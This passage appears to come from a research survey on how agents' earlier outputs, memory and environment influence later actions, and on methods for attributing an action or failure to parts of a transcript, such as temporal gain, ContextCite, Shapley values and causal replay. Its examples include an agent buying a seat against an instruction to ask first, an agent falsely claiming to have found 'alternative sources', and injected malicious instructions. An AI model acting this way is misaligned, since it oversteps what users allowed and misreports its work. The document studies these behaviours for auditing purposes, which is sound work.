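Agents discover much of what they need during a task, and deleting their earlier text can delete those discoveries. Suppose the booking agent finds that the airline's payment page fails whenever the passenger's name contains an accent. It writes this down and plans to finish the remaining passengers first, then retry the payment without the accent. If the harness deletes the agent's text but keeps the tool results, the error messages remain, but the diagnosis, the plan and the reason for the unusual order are gone. The agent has to work them out again or repeat the failed payment. Clean restarts after a failed call carry the same risk.

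*Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) gives a rough estimate of this loss. It describes a system that folds away old interactions but keeps a record of what the agent has established, such as a form it has filled in or exchange rates it has saved. On 40 long computer tasks, hiding this record from the agent cut the share of fully completed tasks from 22.5% to 17.5%, a difference of two tasks. The average partial score, which is less sensitive to chance, fell from 55.9% to 44.0%. The agents made about as many calls without the record as with it, so they didn't compensate by working longer.

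A harness can also take text out of the transcript without destroying it. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, combined summaries with a complete text log of the run, which the agent can search for words or patterns. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B with this and several other methods of managing a long history. On the ContextBench test, the version with the log answered 95% to 97% of questions correctly, while those that discarded text answered at most 21% correctly. On another test, BCP-Multi, its advantage over summaries alone was only 8.8 percentage points. With the log, there is no need to predict which details will matter. But the log also preserves the agent's false notes, and when a search retrieves one, the agent receives it as a tool result.

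Clearing an agent's working environment can do similar harm. *LongDS-Bench* reports an experiment that reset the code environment once in the middle of a data analysis, so the agent had to rebuild its tables and variables. Accuracy rose on tasks where the agent had done badly without a reset and fell on tasks where it had done well. This could be because a reset clears away bad tables as well as good ones, but chance could also produce the pattern. The researchers grouped the tasks by the agent's accuracy without a reset on the same turns they were comparing. Those scores partly reflected luck, so a second run would have moved both groups' scores towards the average even if the reset did nothing.

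### Outputs that return through memory

If an agent stores its outputs, they can still influence its next task after the transcript is cleared. *PAST-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of this memory by wiping the transcript between related tasks, so any improvement from one task to the next must have come through saved notes, files or rules.

Agents store two kinds of experience: full records of earlier runs, and short lessons that a model has distilled from them. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which kind agents rely on, using four memory systems and nine benchmarks. Performance dropped on most tasks when they emptied the full records, shuffled the steps, or swapped in records of unrelated tasks, and the drops from emptying or swapping were severe. Garbling the lessons, replacing them with irrelevant advice,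 or filling the space with strings of symbols usually made little difference.

In one system that stored only lessons, removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but replacing their content with nonsense hardly lowered it. Apparently, having a block of text there helped more than its content did. On two sets of factual questions, neither kind of experience mattered. One agent answered 62% of the first set correctly with its memory intact and 63% to 65% under every change to that memory, presumably because the model could already answer many of the questions without it.

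The records in this study came from successful runs, so the effect of damaging them shows that agents follow good examples, but not that they would copy bad ones. An agent may also be right to ignore a garbled lesson. A lesson that is plausible but wrong would be a harder test.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran a small test of this kind. An agent attempted 30 tasks that involved using everyday apps. It completed 23% with no stored skills, 40% with correct skills, and 20% with skills that contained a false rule, which is about one task fewer than with no skills. GPT-5.5 had written these skills as specific procedures. Zhao and colleagues found that the lessons in their systems were often vague, which may be why changing them made so little difference.

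In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared ways of storing experience over ten rounds of practice, using three models and three benchmarks. Agents that stored full records completed 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored distilled rules and 49.3% for agents that stored both. Agents did best, at 59.9%, when they stored only records, wrote new guidance from them when a task seemed to need it, and discarded that guidance afterwards. Agents with no memory averaged about 41%, so storing rules alongside the records was worse than storing the records alone but still better than having no memory.

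In the cleanest comparison, the only change to the best design was whether the agent discarded its guidance or stored it for later tasks. Llama-4-Scout scored 54.7% on simulated household chores when discarding its guidance and 26.7% when storing it, slightly below its 29.3% with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is stronger on these chores, lost only 3.3 points by storing its guidance.

Wang and colleagues propose that a false rule can lead an agent to derive more false rules, or the same one again. For example, if an agent stores a rule to search the cupboards for the microwave and follows it on later tasks, the records of those tasks will show it searching cupboards. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may derive it again from those records. The direct evidence for this is thin. In most of six settings, rules descended from a bad rule were more likely to be bad, by up to 55 percentage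 points. But a rule counted as bad if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they had retrieved it, so rules for hard tasks would look bad and would tend to descend from other rules for hard tasks. The team describes the result only as an association.

Clearing an agent's memory slows it down, mostly by making it repeat preparation. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five research agents with and without their saved state from earlier tasks. All five converged faster on average when they kept it, mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner, but their final results weren't consistently better. Once the researchers subtracted the quality of that first solution and the time taken to reach it, none of the agents kept an advantage, so the saved state hadn't made their later search more effective.

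### Training on sessions without resets

Most agents train on separate tasks, each beginning with an empty transcript and a fresh environment. An agent that works for a user all week is therefore in a situation it never trained for, which is another form of exposure bias. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that Froger and colleagues tested this in *No Reset* by chaining together tasks from two existing benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for programming. The conversation, memory, files and results of earlier actions carried over from each task to the next. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable when the tasks were chained.

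Their remedy, sequential reinforcement learning, trains the agent on whole chains of tasks so that it experiences the later consequences of its earlier outputs and actions. Voss reports that this made agents more reliable, including on kinds of task not used in training. The training leaves old outputs in place, rather than removing them as a harness might, and lets the agent learn when to use them. In principle, this could reduce the harm old outputs cause while keeping the plans and diagnoses they contain.

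Robots benefit from similar training. *CRONOS* (2026) trained robot-control models with or without tidying the scene after each task, then had them perform four tasks in a row. The two groups did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after ordinary training, and the gap widened on later tasks. The robots had no notes to reread, but their earlier actions affected them through the objects they had moved. An agent's decline over a long session could likewise come from the state of its files rather than from its transcript. Clearing only the transcript between tasks, and then resetting only the files, would show how much each contributes.

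## Which parts of the transcript made a given action likely?

Deleting an agent's earlier outputs across hundreds of conversations shows how much they matter on average, but someone investigating one bad action wants to know which parts of a single recorded run led to it. Several methods work from the recording alone, without letting the agent act again, because a language model can calculate the probability of a text without writing it. An investigator gives the model the transcript up to the action, followed by the action itself, and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the action's tokens. Repeating this with part of the transcript removed shows whether that part made the action more or less likely.

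### Revealing a run piece by piece

Qian and colleagues reveal the components of a run, such as its thoughts, tool calls and observations, to the model in their original order and calculate the log-probability of the final action after each one. The change at each step is the component's temporal gain:

temporal gain of component i = log P(action | components 1 to i) − log P(action | components 1 to i − 1)

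A gain of 2.3 means the component made the action about ten times as likely. The gains add up to the total change between the first component and the complete transcript.

The team then looks inside the components with the largest gains and scores each sentence in two ways:

drop = log P(action | transcript so far) − log P(action | transcript so far without the sentence)

hold = log P(action | the sentence alone) − log P(action | transcript so far)

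Qian and colleagues rank sentences by the sum of two scores, the drop and the hold, both computed on the transcript up to the end of the component that contains the sentence. The drop is how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed, and it is large if the action depended on the sentence. The hold is the action's log-probability given the sentence alone minus its log-probability given the whole transcript so far, and it is large if the sentence is enough by itself. The whole-transcript term cancels in the sum, which leaves log P(action | the sentence alone) − log P(action | everything else so far). A sentence therefore ranks high if it makes the action likely by itself and the rest of the transcript doesn't.

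The test used eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B, and the same model scored them. The agent behaved well in four runs and did something questionable in the other four. One agent was a family financial adviser told to be extremely frugal. A user ignored its advice, bought an expensive gaming laptop, and later reported that the laptop had helped them earn $800. When the user then considered a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommended buying it. The user's report about the laptop had the largest temporal gain, and the sentence about the $800 scored highest within that report.

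In another run, an agent failed to find a report online, claimed to have found "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual about the report. The user's request, which described the report's main findings, had the largest gain. This is evidence that the agent based the manual on the request and that its claim about other sources was false.

In one run, a user reported a knee injury to a fitness coach agent, which switched from heavy lifting to a gentler plan and later recommended low-impact exercises. The coach's own reply about the gentler plan had the largest gain, ahead of the user's report of the injury. The coach may have been following its plan. But the method measures the probability of the exact words of the final recommendation, and an earlier reply in the same style makes those words more likely even if the coach would have given equivalent advice without it. Qian and colleagues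 mention that a measure of similarity in meaning could replace the probability, but they haven't tried one.

To compare methods for scoring sentences, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the team kept only those that all five had marked. The sum of drop and hold ranked one of these sentences first in 93.75% of cases. The drop alone (leave-one-out) and ContextCite, a method based on random deletions, each did so in 81.25%. These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 cases out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. The annotators also judged by reading, so they may have marked sentences that looked relevant but didn't influence the model.

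### One action, three sets of scores

Suppose a user tells the booking agent to ask before buying anything. A search result shows one seat left at a low price. The agent writes that the user would want this seat, then buys it without asking. The table gives invented probabilities of that purchase when the model reads only some of these three parts of the transcript: the user's instruction, the search result, and what the agent wrote before buying. The model always sees the agent's list of tools, so a purchase is possible even without the other text.

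| What the model reads | Probability of the purchase |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.10 |
| Instruction | 0.02 |
| Observation | 0.30 |
| Own statement | 0.40 |
| Instruction and observation | 0.10 |
| Instruction and own statement | 0.20 |
| Observation and own statement | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.70 |

The three parts together raise the probability by 0.60. Methods differ in how they divide this rise among the parts. The scores below use plain probabilities instead of logarithms to keep the arithmetic simple.

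| Method | Instruction | Observation | Own statement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal in the original order | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Remove one at a time | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average over all orders | −0.16 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The score for the observation (the search result) ranges from 0.08 to 0.50, although the agent, the transcript and the purchase are the same in every row. When the model has read only the instruction, the search result raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.10. When the model has also read the agent's statement, the search result raises it from 0.20 to 0.70. A last cheap seat matters much more once the agent has decided that the user would want it. Revealing the parts in order attributes this extra effect entirely to the statement, because the statement comes second. Removing one part at a time counts the extra effect twice, once for each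 part, so the scores add up to more than 0.60.

The scores also depend on whether they are calculated from probabilities or their logarithms. The observation raises the action's probability from 0.02 to 0.10, a factor of five, which gives it a temporal gain of 1.61 on the log scale. The agent's statement then multiplies the probability by seven, a gain of 1.95. The observation therefore seems almost as important as the statement on the log scale, but in plain probabilities, with the order unchanged, its score is less than a seventh of the statement's.

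The last row of the table contains Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Each part's value is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could appear:

Shapley value = average over all orders of [P(action | preceding parts and this part) − P(action | preceding parts)]

Three parts can be ordered in six ways. The observation adds 0.08 in one order, 0.20 in two and 0.50 in three, for an average of 0.33.

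*AgentSHAP* (2025), which uses this method to score an agent's tools, gives the usual argument for it. Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal scores, a part that never makes a difference gets zero, and a part's score on the sum of two measures of success is the sum of its scores on each. These are reasonable rules for sharing a prize, but meeting them doesn't show that each part caused its share of the action. The average also includes orders that couldn't have occurred, such as one where the agent comments on a seat before the search has found it.

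*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the requirement of equal treatment, which lets an investigator weight some orders more than others. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) describes how to exclude orders that put an effect before its cause. If we keep only the three orders in which the search result comes before the agent's statement, the scores become −0.16, 0.16 and 0.60. If we keep only the order in which events happened, we get the scores in the first row of the table, so the temporal gain is the special case with a single order.

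None of these scores measures how much the search result influenced the agent to write its statement. When the investigator removes the search result, the statement stays in the transcript, even though the agent might not have written it without that result. To measure that influence, the investigator has to re-run the agent from the earlier step.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A run with 20 components has more than a million possible combinations, so in practice researchers sample some of them at random. Leave-one-out takes much less, because it needs one calculation for the full text and one for each part (*AttriBoT*, 2024).

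### Random deletions and a linear fit

Even leave-one-out becomes slow for texts with hundreds of sentences. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates every sentence's effect from a small number of random deletions. The method makes several copies of the text, often 32, and deletes each sentence from each copy with probability one half. The model then calculates the probability p of the original response given each copy. The method converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, and fits a formula that predicts this value by adding up one weight for each sentence present. These weights are the attribution scores.

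In one example, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This is possible because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, and the fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero.

An ordinary linear fit to the eight probabilities in the purchase example gives weights of −0.17, 0.32 and 0.42. These are close to the Shapley values because both methods average over many combinations. The fit also predicts an impossible probability of about −0.12 for the instruction alone. ContextCite avoids such predictions by converting the probabilities before fitting. Even with this conversion, a linear formula can't represent two parts that reinforce each other.

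Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting text rather than by asking people. They measured how much the response's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and whether the weights predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention and gradients on question answering and summarising with two small models. They also hid malicious instructions in the text, and ContextCite ranked these instructions as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

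Still, deletions can leave a transcript unlike anything the model normally reads, as Mahale objected, and the action may then become less likely only because the text looks broken. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires, for faithful attribution, that the model has trained on the kind of altered input the method uses. Ordinary agents haven't trained on transcripts with half their sentences missing, and scoring a sentence's hold removes everything except that sentence. Testing the scores with further deletions can't reveal the problem, because those deletions also produce text unlike what the model normally reads.

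### Attention and gradients

Two other methods leave the text unchanged. The first uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. The simplest version averages these weights over all heads. In the ContextCite tests, averaging worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini. A head can attend to a token that doesn't affect the outcome, and different heads serve different functions, so an average mixes useful signals with irrelevant ones.

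*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that instead learns a separate weight for each attention head from the measured effects of random deletions. Learning the weights takes about 64,000 passes through the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single pass and is about as accurate as ContextCite with many deletions. The paper also uses the method to link a reasoning model's final answers to sentences in its earlier thoughts. This is close to what is needed to study how an agent's actions depend on its own earlier outputs, although the thoughts and answer came from a single reply rather than a long agent run.

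The second method uses gradients, which measure how much the action's log-probability would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give a score for every token. These scores can miss the effect of deleting a whole sentence, which is a much larger change. If the agent is already almost certain to buy the seat, small changes to its statement may have no effect, even if removing the statement would prevent the purchase.

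Average attention and the usual gradient score are also never negative. In the purchase example, the instruction to ask first made the purchase less likely. Both methods could give that instruction a high score, and a reader might conclude that the agent bought the seat because of an instruction it disobeyed.

Investigators often can't use either method, because companies that offer models over the internet don't give outsiders access to attention weights or gradients. The gradient method also ran out of memory on the longer runs in the comparison by Qian and colleagues.

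### How accurate are the scores on agent runs?

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these methods on 1,349 agent runs. In each run, language models, with human review, had marked one earlier component as the main cause of the final action.

| Final action | Runs | Temporal gain ranks the main cause first | Leave-one-out ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
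| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The purchase example suggests why temporal gain does better on ordinary tasks. On these tasks, the main cause is usually the user's request, which comes early, so temporal gain credits it before later steps repeat its content. By the final action, the agent's plans and tool calls may contain enough of the request that removing the original, as leave-one-out does, changes little. The result for ordinary tasks includes 117 runs in which the system prompt was the only other candidate, and both methods got all of these right. On the other 292 runs, temporal gain was right 46.9% of the time and leave-one-out 12.0%.

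Both methods did worse when other steps separated the cause from the action, which limits their use for tracing a late action to an early note. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the cause 85.2% of the time when it came immediately before the action and 36.8% when it came earlier.

The benchmark can't show whether a method separates an agent's own outputs from its observations, because Chen and colleagues treat a tool call and its result as a single component.

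*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues against naming one main cause of an action. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first message explains which reservation it chose. The paper's method scores the difference between the recorded action and an alternative without the aspect being explained, such as proceeding without settling on that reservation number. It applies the contrastive view of causes to the action instead of to the text before it.

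The team wrote 1,396 questions about recorded runs and tested the methods on 1,041 of them. GPT-4.1 produced the runs, but its internals weren't available, so the team used three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters for the scoring. Depending on the scoring model, leave-one-out ranked the right source first for 32% to 45% of questions, ContextCite for 37% to 42%, and temporal gain for 0.1% to 26%. The new method, which combines gradients with the similarity between each part and the question, reached 38% to 57%. This comparison favours the new method because the team ran the older ones in their original form, which doesn't use the question. A combination of all three small models reached 64.5%, slightly above the 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which only read the transcript.

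A small model's probabilities describe how the text influences that small model, and GPT-4.1 may have responded to something else. Liu and colleagues examined this using runs by a model with public weights. Some scoring models found the right sources more often than the model that produced the runs, even though they would rarely have taken the same actions. The team concludes that a scoring model doesn't need to imitate the agent. A less favourable reading is that a scoring model can do well on the benchmark by finding where a piece of information first appears, whether or not it influenced the agent. Liu and colleagues distinguish their task from finding causes inside the model.

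### When the agent repeats what it has read

The method was weakest on questions about where a value came from, such as an address or an account number. It found the right source for 36.5% of these, compared with 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 73.3% of its errors, it chose a later mention of the information instead of the original. In one run, the agent found a ZIP code in a customer's order history at step 12, used it to update an order at step 17, and used it again in the final action. The method identified step 17 as the source. An auditor relying on that score would conclude that the agent had followed its own earlier output, when the value had come from the customer's records.

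Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this problem "provenance collapse" in *Tokengeist*. In their main example, an agent tells an airline customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The agent had worked this out four turns earlier from the customer's health problem and an insurance entry in the booking. Scoring the transcript once gave the highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, though that message contains nothing about whether the insurance applies.

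They solve this by repeating the scoring. They find the turns that contributed most to the claim, then score what contributed to each of those turns, and continue until they reach a user message or the system prompt. When they reach a tool result, they move to the call that requested it and look for the source of its arguments. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

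The procedure suits an agent that passes information on accurately, but it has no built-in way to stop at something the agent made up. It traces each of the agent's turns further back, so even an invented claim normally gets a source. For example, it would trace the false note about the refundable Tuesday fare to the search result that the agent had misread, even though the fine print contradicts the note. An investigator therefore has to check at every step whether the earlier text supports the later text. The error entered the transcript at the first statement that its sources don't support.

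Copies cause a related problem. Suppose the agent's note appears twice and either copy alone raises an action's probability from 0.10 to 0.70, with nothing else affecting it. Leave-one-out gives both copies zero, because the other copy always remains. Temporal gain, again in plain probabilities, gives 0.60 to the first copy and zero to the second. The Shapley value gives 0.30 to each.

*One Fact, Many Places* found that models still gave 76% to 94% of their correct answers when the original was masked but the input contained a copy. When every known copy was masked too, they still gave 20% to 53%, perhaps because they could infer or guess the answer.

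Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose scoring each part of a model's input by how much information it adds when the model already has all the other parts. Exact copies therefore each score zero. They consider this an advantage because repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. They give the example of a pedestrian who gets the same directions from two people, and they want the first person to get the credit. But if the second person's directions are an exact copy, their formula gives the first person no credit either. In an agent's transcript, the formula could give zero to every copy of a false note, even if that note decided the action.

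### Adding up the scores by source

An investigator could find how much of an action is due to the agent's own outputs by adding up the scores of everything the agent wrote. This works for temporal gains and Shapley values, which sum to the total change. Leave-one-out scores can't be added this way, because the two copies of the note would contribute nothing to the sum even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.60.

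It is safer to group the transcript by source, with all the instructions in one block, all the observations in another and all the agent's own outputs in a third. The investigator then calculates the action's probability for each of the eight combinations of blocks, as in the purchase example. This prevents repetition within a block from hiding its effect, because all the copies are removed together, but repetition across blocks can still be a problem. If the agent has restated a search result, removing either the result or the restatement may barely change the probability, and only removing both reveals their joint effect.

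The blocks should group text by who wrote it rather than by its label in the transcript, so a file the agent wrote and later reopened belongs with the agent's own outputs. A compaction summary doesn't fit into any single block.

Some methods turn scores into percentages, which can hide a conflict. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a version that drops negative leave-one-out scores and divides the rest by their sum. With the plain probabilities in the purchase example, this gives 45% to the observation, 55% to the agent's statement and 0% to the user's instruction to ask first. The 0% makes the instruction look irrelevant, but the agent bought the seat in spite of it, and the instruction's negative raw score would show that conflict.

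Position can also distort a comparison between sources. The system prompt is at the start of a transcript and the agent's latest outputs are near the end, so a difference in their influence might reflect their distance from the action. *IHDec* (2026) checked for this by moving the system prompt to the end. When models failed to prioritize the system prompt, other messages had more influence than it did in both positions. An agent's own outputs need a similar check, but they are harder to move because later observations often depend on them.

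Even a reliable total for the agent's own outputs would combine statements that accurately repeat an observation with statements the agent got wrong or made up. Separating them requires the same check of whether each statement's sources support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attribution scores can help. Llama-3-8B was much better at telling whether its answers were correct when it read only the sentences ContextCite ranked highest than when it read the whole text.

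## Which earlier step would have changed the result if taken differently?

Scoring a recorded transcript can miss influence that passes through the environment. For example, the booking agent saves its false note to trip.txt and later reads it back. If an investigator corrects only the note at step 3 and scores the booking at step 20, the booking's probability might fall only from 0.95 to 0.90, because the false claim is still in the file. If the investigator instead replays the run from step 3 with the corrected note, the agent saves a correct file and nearly always books Wednesday, which shows that the note determined the booking.

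A replay also produces a new result, so the investigator can count how often the user ends up with a refundable ticket, regardless of how the agent words its last message.

### Five ways to change a step

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables with a rule for producing each one from those before it. The variables are the transcript at each step, the agent's actions, the observations and the outcome. The investigator chooses a function that scores the outcome from 0 to 1.

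An intervention changes one of these variables, and the agent then makes all its later decisions again. Because those decisions are partly random, the investigator runs each intervention many times and compares how often the outcome is bad.

| Intervention at step k | Example in the flight booking |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the same model | The model writes its note on the fares again |
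| Force a chosen action | The note now gives only Wednesday as refundable |
| Replace the observation | The fine print now allows refunds on Tuesday |
| Edit the history | The word "refundable" disappears from the request |
| Swap the model from this step on | A different model reads the fares and finishes the booking |

Redrawing a step is the null case, because neither the model nor the text it reads changes. It measures how much the outcome depended on chance from that step on, and the investigator doesn't need to know the right action. Mahale pointed out that it gives even a decisive step an effect of zero if the model takes the same action every time.

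### Redrawing one step redraws all the later ones

To find the step that mattered in a failed run, Shah keeps the steps before k as recorded, redraws step k and lets the agent finish. Repeating this gives

effect of step k = 1 − P(bad outcome | redraw from step k onwards)

An irrelevant early step can seem to matter, because resampling it makes the agent also redo the later step that did matter. Suppose a failed run has three steps, only the second affects the outcome, and the agent gets that step wrong 30% of the time. Resampling the first step and continuing from there would then succeed 70% of the time, even though the first step has no effect on the outcome.

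| Redraw from | Share of bad outcomes | Effect | Effect minus the next step's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (irrelevant) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Step 2 (decisive) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Step 3 (irrelevant) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Steps 1 and 2 have the same effect, so the size of the effect can't show which one caused the result. Shah's point-of-commitment rule instead picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, the last step where deciding again could still have rescued the run. In a synthetic three-step run whose middle step was decisive, the method picked the middle step and found no significant effect at the last step.

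The rule depends on whether an effect is detectable, not on how large it is, so the step it picks can change with the number of replays. Suppose the false note leads to a Tuesday booking 95% of the time, however the agent takes the later steps. Redrawing only the booking at step 20 then has an effect of 0.05. With ten redraws, the confidence interval would usually include zero. With 200, about ten runs would end differently, the interval would exclude zero, and the rule would pick the booking itself.

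Subtracting the next step's effect, as in the last column of the table, avoids this problem. If the model writes the false note nine times in ten, the effect of redrawing is about 0.14 from step 3 and 0.05 from step 4. The note's own share is therefore about 0.09, more than that of any other step.

### Steps that fail together

Some failures happen only if the agent makes two mistakes. It might misread the fare and then skip a final check that would have caught the error. The point-of-commitment rule picks only the skipped check, although getting either step right would have prevented the failure.

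Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the steps. These are calculated over sets of steps that keep their recorded actions while the model redraws the rest. In Shah's second synthetic run, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and a third step didn't matter. The total effect was 0.91, which corresponds to a 30% chance of error each time the model redraws one of the two steps (1 − 0.3² = 0.91).

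The outcome is bad 9% of the time when both steps are redrawn, 30% when one recorded mistake is kept, and 100% when both are kept. Keeping a mistake therefore adds 0.21 to the probability of a bad outcome if it is the first one kept and 0.70 if it is the second, so each step's exact Shapley value is the average, 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about zero for the irrelevant step, with a total of 0.909. The single-step effects would be 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, far more than the total.

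Shah estimates these values from random orders of the steps, pairing each order with its reverse. He runs the agent again whenever a set of kept steps repeats, because reusing the old result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is known. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that Shah validated the method only on these two synthetic models and did not report how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. In real runs, unlike the synthetic ones, keeping a late action while redrawing an early one can also produce nonsense, such as paying for a seat that the agent never selected.

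### Does repairing a step show that it was at fault?

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces actions with corrected ones instead of redrawing them. For each step in a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), with rates ranging from 21.9% on a set of hard web questions to 52.4% on school mathematics. Three repeats on the same 12 failures repaired seven, eight and six of them.

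The method repaired 41.2% of failures on the programming tests, the only set where the corrected code was run. On the other three sets, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The model that proposed corrections also received the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the team withheld the answer, the success rate of individual corrections fell by 21 percentage points on the hard web questions and by 6 on medical ones. It rose by 6 on programming and barely changed on mathematics.

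A larger problem is that a correction can rescue a run even when it's made at a step that wasn't at fault. If the booking agent checks the fare rules at step 19, it avoids the wrong ticket, even though it made the mistake at step 3. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute most failures to one to three steps. Yet when they tried five corrections at each of 825 steps from 100 failed mathematics runs, at least two of the five worked at 615 of the steps. That is about six steps per run, so a successful correction did little to identify the step that went wrong.

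A correction can also get credit for luck, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract that chance. They restore the environment to its state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action there, and let the same agent continue five times. They also do this with the agent's original action, as a placebo:

causal repair = P(success | replacement action) − P(success | original action)

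The placebo removes the effect of redrawing the later steps, just as subtracting the next step's effect does for redraws. Canale and Soulis applied it to small models in a simulated back office where the tools are deterministic. They kept 62 failed runs in which the placebo succeeded at most 20% of the time (3.5% on average). Thirteen stronger models each read the runs and chose one action to replace in each run. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Canale and Soulis say that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause of the failure.

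### Naming the faulty step

In most work on failed runs, a model reads the transcript and tries to identify the step where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced this task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, along with Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

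*Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ErrorProbe, which starts at the visible symptom and traces the flow of information backwards, leaving out messages that didn't contribute to it. One model then proposes explanations, a second tests them by running code from the transcript or checking conditions, and a third selects which to accept. ErrorProbe also stores confirmed error patterns for later cases. The table compares ErrorProbe with a single reading of the transcript, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

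| Test set | Right step, single reading | Right step, ErrorProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Programming runs with inserted errors | 8.7% | 39.4% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 41.3% | 59.5% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 13.8% | 29.3% |
| Average | 21.3% | 42.7% |

ErrorProbe only checks whether a step contains an error. It doesn't restart the agent to find out whether fixing that error would have changed the result, though *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* groups it with CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay as methods that intervene on a run. ErrorProbe also performs poorly on silent failures, where the agent produces something valid but wrong, such as a false note about a fare, and no check flags it.

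*ReCast* (2026) tested three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, by having them go through transcripts step by step. They found the right step in only 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and a similar benchmark. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) modelled how errors spread through a run and improved on the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 and 4.40 points on the two parts of Who&When.

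Perfect accuracy on such a benchmark would only show agreement with its labels. Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, so each label is a claim about a run that never happened. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) has one model infer this step from the log and others check its answer against the same log, but they could all be wrong in the same way about what the agent would have done next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite a study of more than 3,100 runs in which a language model attributed some failures to accumulated errors in the agent's history, but nobody removed those errors to test whether the agent would then succeed.

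Guessing by position also scores well on some benchmarks. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis in which always naming the last step as decisive was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, the same guess did little better than chance. In their own test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its causal repair by 17.1 points.

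A failure may also have no faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed customer-service runs to find the earliest action after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final database. Most of the failures had no such action, because the agent had omitted something rather than done something wrong. For these runs, the paper instead labeled the point where the agent gave up.

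Researchers can get labels with a known cause by replaying a successful run up to some step and inserting an error there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that *Who&When Pro* produced 12,326 labels in this way. These labels mark where the experimenters inserted an error, but a model's own errors may look different. For real failures, *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents in commercial use, describes replays that change the model, the instructions and the tools separately, where feasible. If the replays can't isolate a cause, the failure keeps a label such as "unknown".

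### Changing what comes from outside

Replay can also measure how much an observation mattered. *Bridge Evidence* did this by deleting documents from the runs of an agent that answered questions with up to four Wikipedia searches. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. That passage alone would not help a model answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

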